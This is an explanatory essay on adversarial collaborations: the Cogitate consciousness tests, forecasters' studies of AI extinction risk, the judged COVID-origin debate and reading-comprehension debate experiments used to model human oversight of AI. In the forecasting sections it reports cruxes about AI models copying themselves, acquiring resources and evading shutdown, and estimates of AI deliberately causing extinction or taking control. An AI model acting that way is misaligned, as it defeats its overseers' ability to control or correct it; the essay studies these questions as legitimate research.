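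The missing response at the end needed a different explanation. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), who include the GNWT proponent Lionel Naccache, write in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that the theory does not directly predict a response at that point, because the brain would ignite only if the person noticed the image disappear. That could be true, since participants had no reason to care when most of the images disappeared, and people can see a picture without noticing the moment it goes. But the prediction that Ferrante and colleagues report contained no such exception, and it is hard to believe that people watching a single bright image on a blank screen hardly ever noticed it disappear.

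### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium announced its first results in New York in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading theory that had passed an experimental test. In their view, the experiment had tested side predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central ideas, which nobody knew how to test.

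The critics set out their case more fully in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (2025). One common complaint is that nobody can calculate phi for anything as complex as a human brain. Tononi and his colleagues replied in *Consciousness or Pseudo-Consciousness?* (2025) that the dispute was between two paradigms. IIT starts from the properties of experience and asks what physical system could have them, whereas most of its critics start from what the brain computes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote in a 2025 essay for Nautilus that he and a colleague thought the charge of pseudoscience was unwarranted, but they also criticised the defence from IIT's supporters.

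The letter was right that the experiment did not test IIT's central idea, and Ferrante and colleagues say the same about both theories. They tested where and when the proposed mechanisms operate in the brain, and noted that a theorist could revise those details and keep the mathematical or computational core. If IIT's successes therefore don't support its core, its failures don't count against that core either, and the same is true of GNWT. No result from Cogitate could have settled whether IIT is scientific, because the two sides disagreed about what makes a theory of consciousness scientific.

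### The next round of tests

The *Protocol* paper by Gibbons and colleagues sets out a follow-up in monkeys and mice that should deal with some of the excuses. The researchers will record from individual neurons and directly interfere with the prefrontal cortex, stimulating it electrically in monkeys and silencing it with light in mice. This should disrupt information about the stimulus in the parietal cortex, further back, if GNWT is right, but the information should survive at the back of the brain if IIT is right.

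Both predictions can be correct, though they sound opposed. In mice, GNWT passes if interference makes the stimulus harder to read from the parietal cortex, and IIT passes if the stimulus can still be read from the parietal or sensory areas at better than chance. If parietal accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, with chance at 50%, both theories would pass.

The plan also shows how one round of excuses shapes the next. GNWT now has only a "weak theoretical commitment" to a response when the stimulus disappears, so the theory can pass the timing question without one. The researchers will first check whether neurons respond strongly on some trials and weakly on others, as they might if the animal only sometimes noticed the stimulus disappear. If so, they will look for the response only in the trials with strong activity. This selection makes a positive result much more likely, so most of the evidence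 would have to come from the first check. But this time the proponents have stated the exception in advance, so readers can judge it before the results arrive.

Cogitate has also made data public, so supporters of either theory, or of neither, can run new analyses on recordings that both sides helped to plan. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* and *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, both published in May 2026, describe the data.

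### Whether a theory can always escape

Seth's essay connects the lack of a verdict with the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science. Every prediction depends on assumptions beyond the theory itself, such as that the electrodes were in the right places, so when a prediction fails, a theorist can always blame an assumption and keep the theory.

A failed prediction should count more against a theory the more people trusted the assumptions beforehand. Suppose an onlooker gives a theory a 50% chance of being right. The predicted result is certain to appear if the theory and the assumptions are both right, and otherwise has a 50% chance of appearing. If the result does not appear, an onlooker who was 90% sure of the assumptions should lower the theory's probability from 50% to about 9%, because the chance of this failure was 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% if the theory is right and 50% if it is wrong.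 An onlooker who was only 50% sure of the assumptions should lower it to about 33%.

A theorist who decides afterwards that the test was doubtful all along is in effect replacing the 90% with the 50%. Nothing can prevent this, and sometimes the theorist will be right. But when rivals have publicly agreed that a test is fair, onlookers can see the change. In an ordinary exchange of papers, there may be no earlier judgement to compare it with.

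This is why Kahneman thought the method could advance science even if, as he expected, the adversaries did not change their minds. He borrowed the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between theories that their supporters refine productively and theories that they merely defend. Eventually, he said, everyone can see which kind a theory is, "except perhaps the theorist". His example was behavioural priming, the idea that subtle cues such as words about old age can make people walk more slowly. Its leading researchers never conceded, but he said that after failed replications everyone knew a graduate student would be unwise to work on it.

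That may be too optimistic about onlookers. Researchers kept citing the classic study of ego depletion almost as favourably after a large replication failed. Kahneman publicly retracted a book chapter that relied on priming research, but said his view of how the mind works had not changed at all. Finding out whether Cogitate changed anyone's mind would require comparing consciousness researchers' beliefs before and after it, as McDiarmid did for psychologists and replications.

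The method makes an onlooker's job easier. Someone who cannot judge an argument about brain rhythms can still check whether a prediction came true, and whether the explanation for its failure came before or after the result. The judge of an AI debate could similarly ask each debater to say at the start what evidence would count against its answer. But this works only if someone can get that evidence, and the forecasters who later collaborated on the risk from AI could not run an experiment to see who was right.

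## Forecasters who argued about the risk from AI

People who disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction this century have only arguments and AI's behavior in the meantime as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has twice brought such people together and measured how much their estimates changed.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's reasoning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential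 Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group had persuaded the other much, even though they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

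The organisers suspected that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can check the forecast for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else would be. This fits the organisers' explanation, but someone who thinks the danger will come only with much more advanced AI would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

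Readers of the results tended to blame the tournament for the lack of convergence. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant said that the discussion tailed off, and another had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, the views of better-informed people who concentrated on AI should have converged more.

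### Eight weeks on one question

The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration that used forecasts instead of experiments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

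The sceptics read the case for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

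| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean moved away from the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed an estimate only to correct a typing error.

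Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written for itself. This is a fairly easy test, since people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, the match makes Alexander's explanation much less likely for these 22 people.

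### How the forecasters found and scored cruxes

The main task was to find cruxes, narrower questions whose answers would change somebody's mind about the main one. Almost all had to have an answer by 2030. Participants and staff suggested about 250. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions, which took participants about ten minutes each, and asked them to spend about an hour on each of four more. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. The team then calculated what each person's probability of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

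Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by how much of a person's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show a certain dangerous ability by 2030. Learning that AI will show the ability by then would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and learning that it won't would lower it to 15.7%. A question whose answer settled whether the catastrophe would happen would score 100%. Alice's question about the ability scores about 2%, which was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes. The median score for each person's own best question was about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

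Another measure was how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's views. The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One of two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

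In a typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22% chance that the evaluators find the abilities, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the report's logarithmic scale, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

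The scores are low partly because a very confident forecaster, stubborn or not, should expect to change their mind only rarely. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The team also did not ask what people would think if several of these events happened together, so nobody knows how much of the gap all the cruxes combined would explain.

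The sceptics' predictions of how they would respond to alarming news are more telling. If evaluators found that AI could replicate and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1%. If AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, they would raise it to 1.3%. Both figures are far below the concerned group's initial estimate.

Each side's most informative crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics these were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were five named researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If at least three of the five halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change theirs. Finding out whether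 the researchers change their minds would be expected to increase the typical disagreement by about 10%, mostly because the researchers probably won't, and the concerned group would then become slightly more worried.

These conditional forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median forecast was that the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour's work, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast if the disasters did not happen. Some participants may have reasoned that early disasters would provoke a strong response. But if an hour's thought can reverse the direction of a crux, the scores are only a rough guide to what would change people's minds.

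### The disagreement about the longer term

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of the economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three of the sceptics said it would never happen.

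The groups came closer when the question covered a thousand years and included outcomes less extreme than extinction, such as AI halving the human population or making people's lives very bad. These were the median probabilities that at least one such outcome would happen in each period:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
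| Never in this time | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. The two groups' totals for something terrible happening are close, at 40% for the concerned forecasters and 30% for the sceptics, partly because the question grouped very different outcomes together. They still disagreed widely on whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, with medians of 12% for the concerned forecasters and 0.02% for the sceptics.

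Much of the remaining difference came from what each side assumed would happen by default. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong. If it takes five steps, for instance, each with a 25% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 0.1%. Concerned participants said that survival would require several things to go right. If it takes two safeguards, each with a 90% chance of holding, the risk is 19%. The inputs are invented, but the arithmetic is correct in both cases and the results are close to the two groups' final medians. Arguing about any single step would not show a listener which description of the problem to start from.

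Sceptics also put less trust in long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. The concerned group replied that past experience is a poor guide to something as new as an AI more capable than people. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups disagreed about both AI and what counts as good evidence.

### What has happened since

By mid-2025 the Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of AI models, and to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

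| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had. This supports the experts' view of AI progress, though all four results came from the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they aren't four independent successes. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as the cost of hydrogen, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming nothing would change.

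The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk, and found that every correlation was close to zero. An onlooker therefore can't use the overall accuracy scores to decide whom to believe about extinction. This does not rule out a link between being right about AI in particular and being right about its dangers, because skill at predicting hydrogen prices, for example, may have little to do with understanding AI.

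Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

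One of the 2023 cruxes was whether AI would solve a problem from a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which Todd counts as part of the progress in mathematics that almost nobody predicted. This should hardly affect either group's view of the risk, judging by their earlier answers. The median sceptic had put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved a listed problem and 0.10% if it did not, and the median concerned participant had put it at 20% and 23.75% respectively.

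Another crux was whether AI would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. AI is already close to that level. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026), the Institute found in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In a competition described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals still beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was not statistically significant. If AI does beat the superforecasters, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise only to 0.2%.

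Correctly predicting the pace of AI doesn't settle the argument about extinction. Faster progress weakens one of the sceptics' reasons, that AI dangerous enough to kill everyone would probably not arrive before 2100. It has less bearing on their other reasons, which were that killing every human is very hard, that AI may never acquire goals that require it, and that people would react to early signs of danger. Humanity's survival so far doesn't favour either side, since even someone who puts the risk at 25% by 2100 could have thought extinction by 2026 very unlikely.

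### Whether events moved people more than arguments

During the two months of the collaboration, OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to take the risks of AI seriously. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the political and public response was the reason. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had changed. Only one of the six mentioned something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI taking control without a catastrophe, and the last gave no reason.

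By the participants' own account, the news influenced them more than many hours of discussion did. This is weak evidence, because only six people gave explanations and people often misjudge what has influenced them. The arguments may also have affected how they read the news. Sceptics had argued that society would respond to the danger, and when it began to, some concerned participants moved in the sceptics' direction. The discussion might have made that response seem more important to them, but it is hard to tell because nobody followed a similar group who saw the same news without the discussion.

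Concerned forecasters often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet a few changed their estimates substantially when policymakers merely began paying attention. These few moved more than they had predicted, unlike the rivals Kahneman described, who gave less ground than they had promised after an unwelcome result. The low crux scores may therefore underestimate how much future events will move people. The best test would be to ask the same 22 people again and compare their new estimates with those they predicted in 2023.

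Another defence of argument is that the participants had heard most of the arguments before. The concerned group worked on AI risk or knew it well, and the sceptics had already spent months in the tournament. If a good argument had moved them in earlier years, their first estimates in April 2023 already reflected it, and hearing it again gave them no reason to move further. News could still move them because it was new to everybody.

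This reply is largely right about the collaboration, and the way the Institute chose participants strengthens it. Sceptics had to have put the risk below 1% in the tournament, which excluded anyone whom the tournament's arguments had made much more worried. The reply works less well for the tournament itself. If Alexander was right, many people there were meeting the arguments for the first time, and their forecasts still changed little. But they had less time for each question, and some of them had probably formed an opinion about AI before they arrived. A fairer test of the arguments would use listeners who had not yet taken a side and who heard both cases at length.

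## The judged debate on the origin of COVID-19

In a debate about the origin of COVID-19, two judges heard both sides argue at length over whether the virus passed to people from an animal at a market in Wuhan or escaped from a laboratory there. Both judges reached the same verdict, which became public in February 2024, but the origin is still unknown.

### The bet and its rules

Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes probabilistic analyses of disputed questions, and Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a little-known programmer and physics student, took the bet on COVID-19, although the stake was a large part of his net worth. He had started out neutral or slightly in favour of a lab leak, but his own research had left him more than 90% sure that the idea was wrong. The fullest account of the debate is Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book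 Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a $1,000 fee.

The two sides advertised for judges and agreed on two. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a Stanford doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with a doctorate from MIT and experience in mathematical virology. The contestants paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The judges probably knew more of the underlying science than Wilf or Miller did, unlike judges in debate-based oversight, but much less about this particular question.

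The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genetics and how to weigh the evidence. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, spoke for Rootclaim on genetics. The sides exchanged slides before each session. In the session, both presented their arguments and then spent about three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. They also answered written questions from the judges. After about 15 hours of argument in total, each judge could choose either side or declare a draw.

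Miller had guessed that each judge was 80% likely to side with him. If their votes were independent, the chance of both going against him would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Both sided with him, but they had watched the same debate, so the second vote adds less evidence than an independent one would.

### The first cases at the market

Rootclaim's case relied heavily on two facts. The outbreak began in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading coronavirus laboratory, and the virus has an insertion of 12 genetic letters that its closest known relatives lack. The insertion creates a "furin cleavage site", which helps the virus infect human airways. In 2018 the institute and American colleagues had applied for a grant to add such sites to bat viruses.

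Miller replied that the grant was refused, that the American team was supposed to do the engineering, and that the institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to turn into COVID-19. He also argued that the site was clumsy and that no engineer would have chosen it.

Miller's own best evidence was the link between early cases and the Huanan Seafood Market, which sold live wildlife. The first five confirmed patients were vendors there, and about half of the next 40 had links to it. About one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so he put the chance that a lab leak would first show up there at one in 10,000.

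Wilf answered that doctors had found market cases because they were looking for them. He also pointed to a Mr Chen, who had no connection to the market and reportedly fell ill on 8 December, three days before the first vendor. Miller said the search for market links began only on 30 December, too late to have biased the earliest cases. He said Chen had gone into hospital with dental problems on the 8th and caught the virus there about a week later. Wilf objected that this account came from a single anonymous interview, and that whoever infected Chen had no known link to the market either.

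Wilf also argued that a crowded, badly ventilated market with cold, wet surfaces was a likely place for an outbreak wherever the virus came from. While China was otherwise almost free of COVID, new outbreaks had started at seafood markets such as Xinfadi in Beijing, where wildlife was not the cause. Miller blamed imported frozen fish for those outbreaks. He added that cases at Huanan had doubled every three and a half days, as they did elsewhere, so the market had not made the virus spread unusually fast.

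Both judges largely accepted Miller's argument. In the calculations that accompanied their decisions, Stansifer treated the first cases at the market as 2,000 times more likely if the virus came from an animal than if it came from a lab, and van Treuren used a figure of 1,000. But neither gave separate weight to Miller's point that positive samples were concentrated around the wildlife stalls.

The argument continued after the verdict. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* quotes Wilf's reply that frozen fish goes to many places, so it can't explain why the outbreaks kept appearing at markets. Alexander answered that some outbreaks had also begun at docks, warehouses and a processing plant. Chen's case is also still in dispute. Weissman (2026), a critique of the market evidence, quotes a joint report by the World Health Organization and China, which said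 the first known patient, from 8 December, had never been exposed to the market.

### Multiplying disputed ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Wilf accused his critics of leaving out half of this calculation. Miller's one in 10,000 is the chance that the virus would first be seen at the market if it had leaked from a lab. The ratio would be 10,000 only if an animal origin made it certain that the virus would first be seen there. Wilf put that chance below 3% for an animal origin, and thought it overconfident to go below 1% for a lab leak. Using 3% and 1% gives a ratio of only 3.

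Disagreements like this grow quickly when an analyst multiplies many ratios. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) began with odds of about 111 to 1 in favour of an ordinary animal origin over a lab escape. It then applied nine ratios, including 20 for the outbreak being in Wuhan and 8 for the furin cleavage site. Together they multiplied the odds of a lab escape by 3,200, which made it about 29 times as likely as an animal origin. Suppose a critic thinks each of the nine ratios is too favourable to the lab by a factor of two. The critic's combined figure is 3,200 divided by 2⁹, or 6.25, which reverses the conclusion to about 18 to 1 in favour of an animal origin.

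Multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, or that the analyst has allowed for any connection between them. Alexander gives the example of two odd features of the cleavage site. If an engineer had a one in 10 chance of choosing the first and a one in 20 chance of choosing the second, and the choices were independent, the chance of both would be one in 200. But an engineer who was deliberately testing unusual sites might well choose both. If choosing the first made the second 50% likely, the chance of both would be one in 20.

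Alexander put everyone's numbers into a common format of starting odds and 23 further items. The table shows two of the items, with his figures and those of Daniel Filan, who also watched the debate. The starting odds already account for the outbreak being in Wuhan, but they are set as if the institute was working on the virus, and later items correct for doubts about that.

| | Starting odds for a lab leak | First cases at the market | Genetic insertion | Final odds |
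|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 4.4 to 1 | 4,000 for an animal | 5 for a lab | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for an animal |
| Rootclaim | 80 to 1 | 2 for an animal | 20 for a lab | 533 to 1 for a lab |
| Stansifer | 128 to 1 | 2,000 for an animal | 20 for a lab | 1,302 to 1 for an animal |
| Van Treuren | 165 to 1 | 1,000 for an animal | 25 for a lab | 285 to 1 for an animal |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 | 500 for an animal | 50 for a lab | 17 to 1 for an animal |
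| Filan | 5 to 1 | 333 for an animal | 24 for a lab | 25 to 1 for an animal |

Alexander later accepted that Miller had offered his extreme final odds only to mock the method, so they should not be taken seriously. Even without Miller's figure, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of almost 700,000.

Both judges started with odds more favourable to a lab leak than Rootclaim's, and they gave the insertion at least as much weight as Rootclaim did. They differed from Rootclaim mainly over the market evidence. If Stansifer had used Rootclaim's ratio of 2 for that evidence, his final odds for an animal origin would have fallen from 1,302 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. The same change would have led Van Treuren to favour a lab leak by nearly 2 to 1, and Alexander by about 15 to 1. Rootclaim's conclusion is just as sensitive to this ratio. With Stansifer's ratio, Rootclaim would have favoured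 an animal origin by about 2 to 1.

The judges did not put much trust in these calculations. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence before attempting one, and doubted that the method was appropriate. He included it because he had criticised Rootclaim's at length and thought it fair to offer his own. Besides calculating, Van Treuren reasoned through the question intuitively and was relieved to get the same answer. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because the intuition goes into choosing the numbers, where readers are less likely to notice it.

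Other analysts have disagreed by even more. In The Money Illusion's *Three Bayesian estimates*, an economist gave odds of 10 to 1 for an animal market. The same piece reports that Andrew Levin, using essentially the same data, gave odds of 100 million to 1 for a lab leak.

### Rootclaim's objections to the verdict

Losing did not change Wilf's mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published a new analysis giving a lab leak a higher probability than before. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blamed the verdict partly on his side's caution. He said Rootclaim had avoided extreme ratios to allow for mistakes in its reasoning, while Miller had not. Wilf thought that judges who couldn't decide between the two sides' ratios had settled on some average, which favoured the side with the more extreme ones.

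On the market, the judges seem to have been persuaded by Miller's argument, since averaging the two sides' ratios doesn't explain their figures. The natural average for ratios is the geometric mean, which for Miller's 4,000 and Rootclaim's 2 is about 89, and the judges' figures were more than ten times higher. The complaint is stronger for the insertion. Wilf said he could have argued that such a site had only a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but he claimed a ratio of just 20, and the judges' figures were close to that. Combining a ratio of 20 for a lab with the market's 10,000 for an animal gives 500 to 1 for an animal. Replacing the 20 with a million gives 100 to 1 for a lab. A judge who takes both sides' numbers literally therefore gives debaters a reason to exaggerate.

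Wilf also pointed out that if the market really is 10,000 to 1 evidence for an animal origin and the insertion really is 10,000 to 1 evidence for a lab origin, then an extraordinary coincidence has happened whichever is true. It is more likely that someone has miscalculated. Alexander agreed and lowered some of his own ratios.

Wilf's other objections concerned the format. Miller could recall the details of many studies and had slides ready for almost any challenge. In his closing argument, Wilf said that Miller "probably knows the best in the world on origins at this point". He felt that Miller had won many small arguments about individual facts while the judges lost sight of the larger picture. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about debates that narrow to one point. For future debates, Wilf wanted written exchanges, which would depend less on memory and quick thinking. He also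 wanted more feedback from the judges so that he could correct misunderstandings before they decided.

Alexander liked both proposals but doubted that they would have changed the result. The judges had spent most of their 100 hours away from the debate, checking claims and writing their decisions, so speed on camera probably mattered less than it seemed to viewers. Miller's preparation would also have helped him in a written debate. A judge can't easily tell whether the better-prepared side is winning because it is right or because it has worked harder. This should be less of a problem in debates between two copies of the same AI model, since neither starts with more knowledge or skill.

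Miller was satisfied with the outcome and declined a rematch. He called the bet a rare chance to make money by debunking a conspiracy theory, since it is usually much easier to make money by spreading one.

Some viewers changed their minds a great deal. Alexander went from about even odds to 90% for an animal origin, and another viewer who wrote about the debate went from 65–80% for a lab leak to less than 10%. But people who watch 15 hours of argument and then write about it are not typical. A prediction market on who would win began at 70 to 30 for Rootclaim and moved strongly towards Miller as the recordings came out. On a separate market about the origin, the probability of a lab leak fell only from about 70% to 60%. Some traders may have thought that Miller was the better debater but wrong, although Alexander suspected that most of them had not watched the debate.

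### Expert and official opinion

Most experts who have given a probability agree with the judges but are less confident. The judges' calculations imply probabilities above 99% for an animal origin. At about the time of the verdict, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries. This survey appears to be the source of the averages in the encyclopedia article *COVID-19 lab leak theory*, 77% for an animal origin and 21% for a lab leak. Superforecasters at the Good Judgment Project put an animal origin at 75%, but they had used the debate as a source, so their estimate does not independently support the verdict. If the experts' average is about right, there is roughly a one in five chance that both judges chose the wrong side.

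Intelligence agencies are divided. According to Grokipedia's *COVID-19 lab leak theory*, the FBI favours a lab leak with moderate confidence, while the US Department of Energy and, since 2025, the CIA favour it with low confidence. Germany's foreign intelligence service put the probability at 80–90%. The American confidence levels describe how good the agencies think their information is, so they can't be converted into probabilities. Science-Based Medicine reports in a 2026 overview that the intelligence community as a whole cannot reach a confident conclusion without more evidence, and that scientists have consistently favoured an animal origin.

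Individual views are also still changing. In *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, Turley (2026) quotes Ashish Jha, a former White House COVID-19 official. Jha thought the outbreak was almost surely natural when he took the job, but now considers a lab leak more likely, partly because of information he has learned since. Governments may have information that is not public, which neither Miller nor Wilf could have shown the judges.

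The debate therefore shows that judges can reach a clear verdict while the parties move further apart, but it cannot show that the verdict was correct.

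## Judges who cannot read the text under debate

Researchers have mostly measured judge accuracy using short stories, because they can check what happens in a story but can't check the origin of COVID-19. Two debaters read a story and argue over a hard question about it, and a judge who has not read it picks the answer. The debaters can therefore see evidence that the judge cannot. This information gap stands in for the gap between a very capable AI and the person supervising it.

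The questions come from *QuALITY*, a collection that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built from texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The question writers had read the whole text. Readers in a hurry could answer only about half of the questions, while careful readers got 93.5% right. For debates, researchers mostly chose old science fiction stories that judges were unlikely to know. They cut each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

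### Two early failures

In the first attempts, debate did not help the judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story, in up to 500 characters and with one to three excerpts as support. The judges were 194 online workers, who could search the story for 90 seconds. They had either the story alone, the story and the excerpts, or the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

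The excerpts improved the workers' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Across three groups of questions, the workers were right 63–70% of the time with the story alone, 72–74% with the excerpts added, and 68–72% with both the excerpts and the arguments. About a quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, which was sensible because half of the arguments defended a wrong answer.

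The writers had worked separately, so none had pointed out the flaws in another's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttal in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. New writers attacked the original arguments, and 16 judges, the better-performing half of a larger group, had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without any arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant.

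Poor writing does not seem to be the reason. The researchers reread a sample and scored the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, and most rebuttals answered the argument they were aimed at.

### Better debaters and a judge without the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed almost everything except the questions. Its 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted, which the software highlighted to show that they were genuine. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions, and after every round gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

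Judges' scores depended on the final probability they gave the right answer. A judge who ended at 50% scored −1, one who gave the right answer 99% scored almost 0, and one who gave the wrong answer 99% scored −6.6. Each extra round lowered the score by 0.05, to discourage judges from prolonging a debate until they had seen most of the story.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for a randomly assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants assigned the wrong answer misled them 40% of the time. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

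The evidence for the ten-point gap is only moderately strong. The gap was barely statistically significant, both before and after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. The consultancies also began months after the debates, with a somewhat different set of people. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, and judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% accurate in consultancies.

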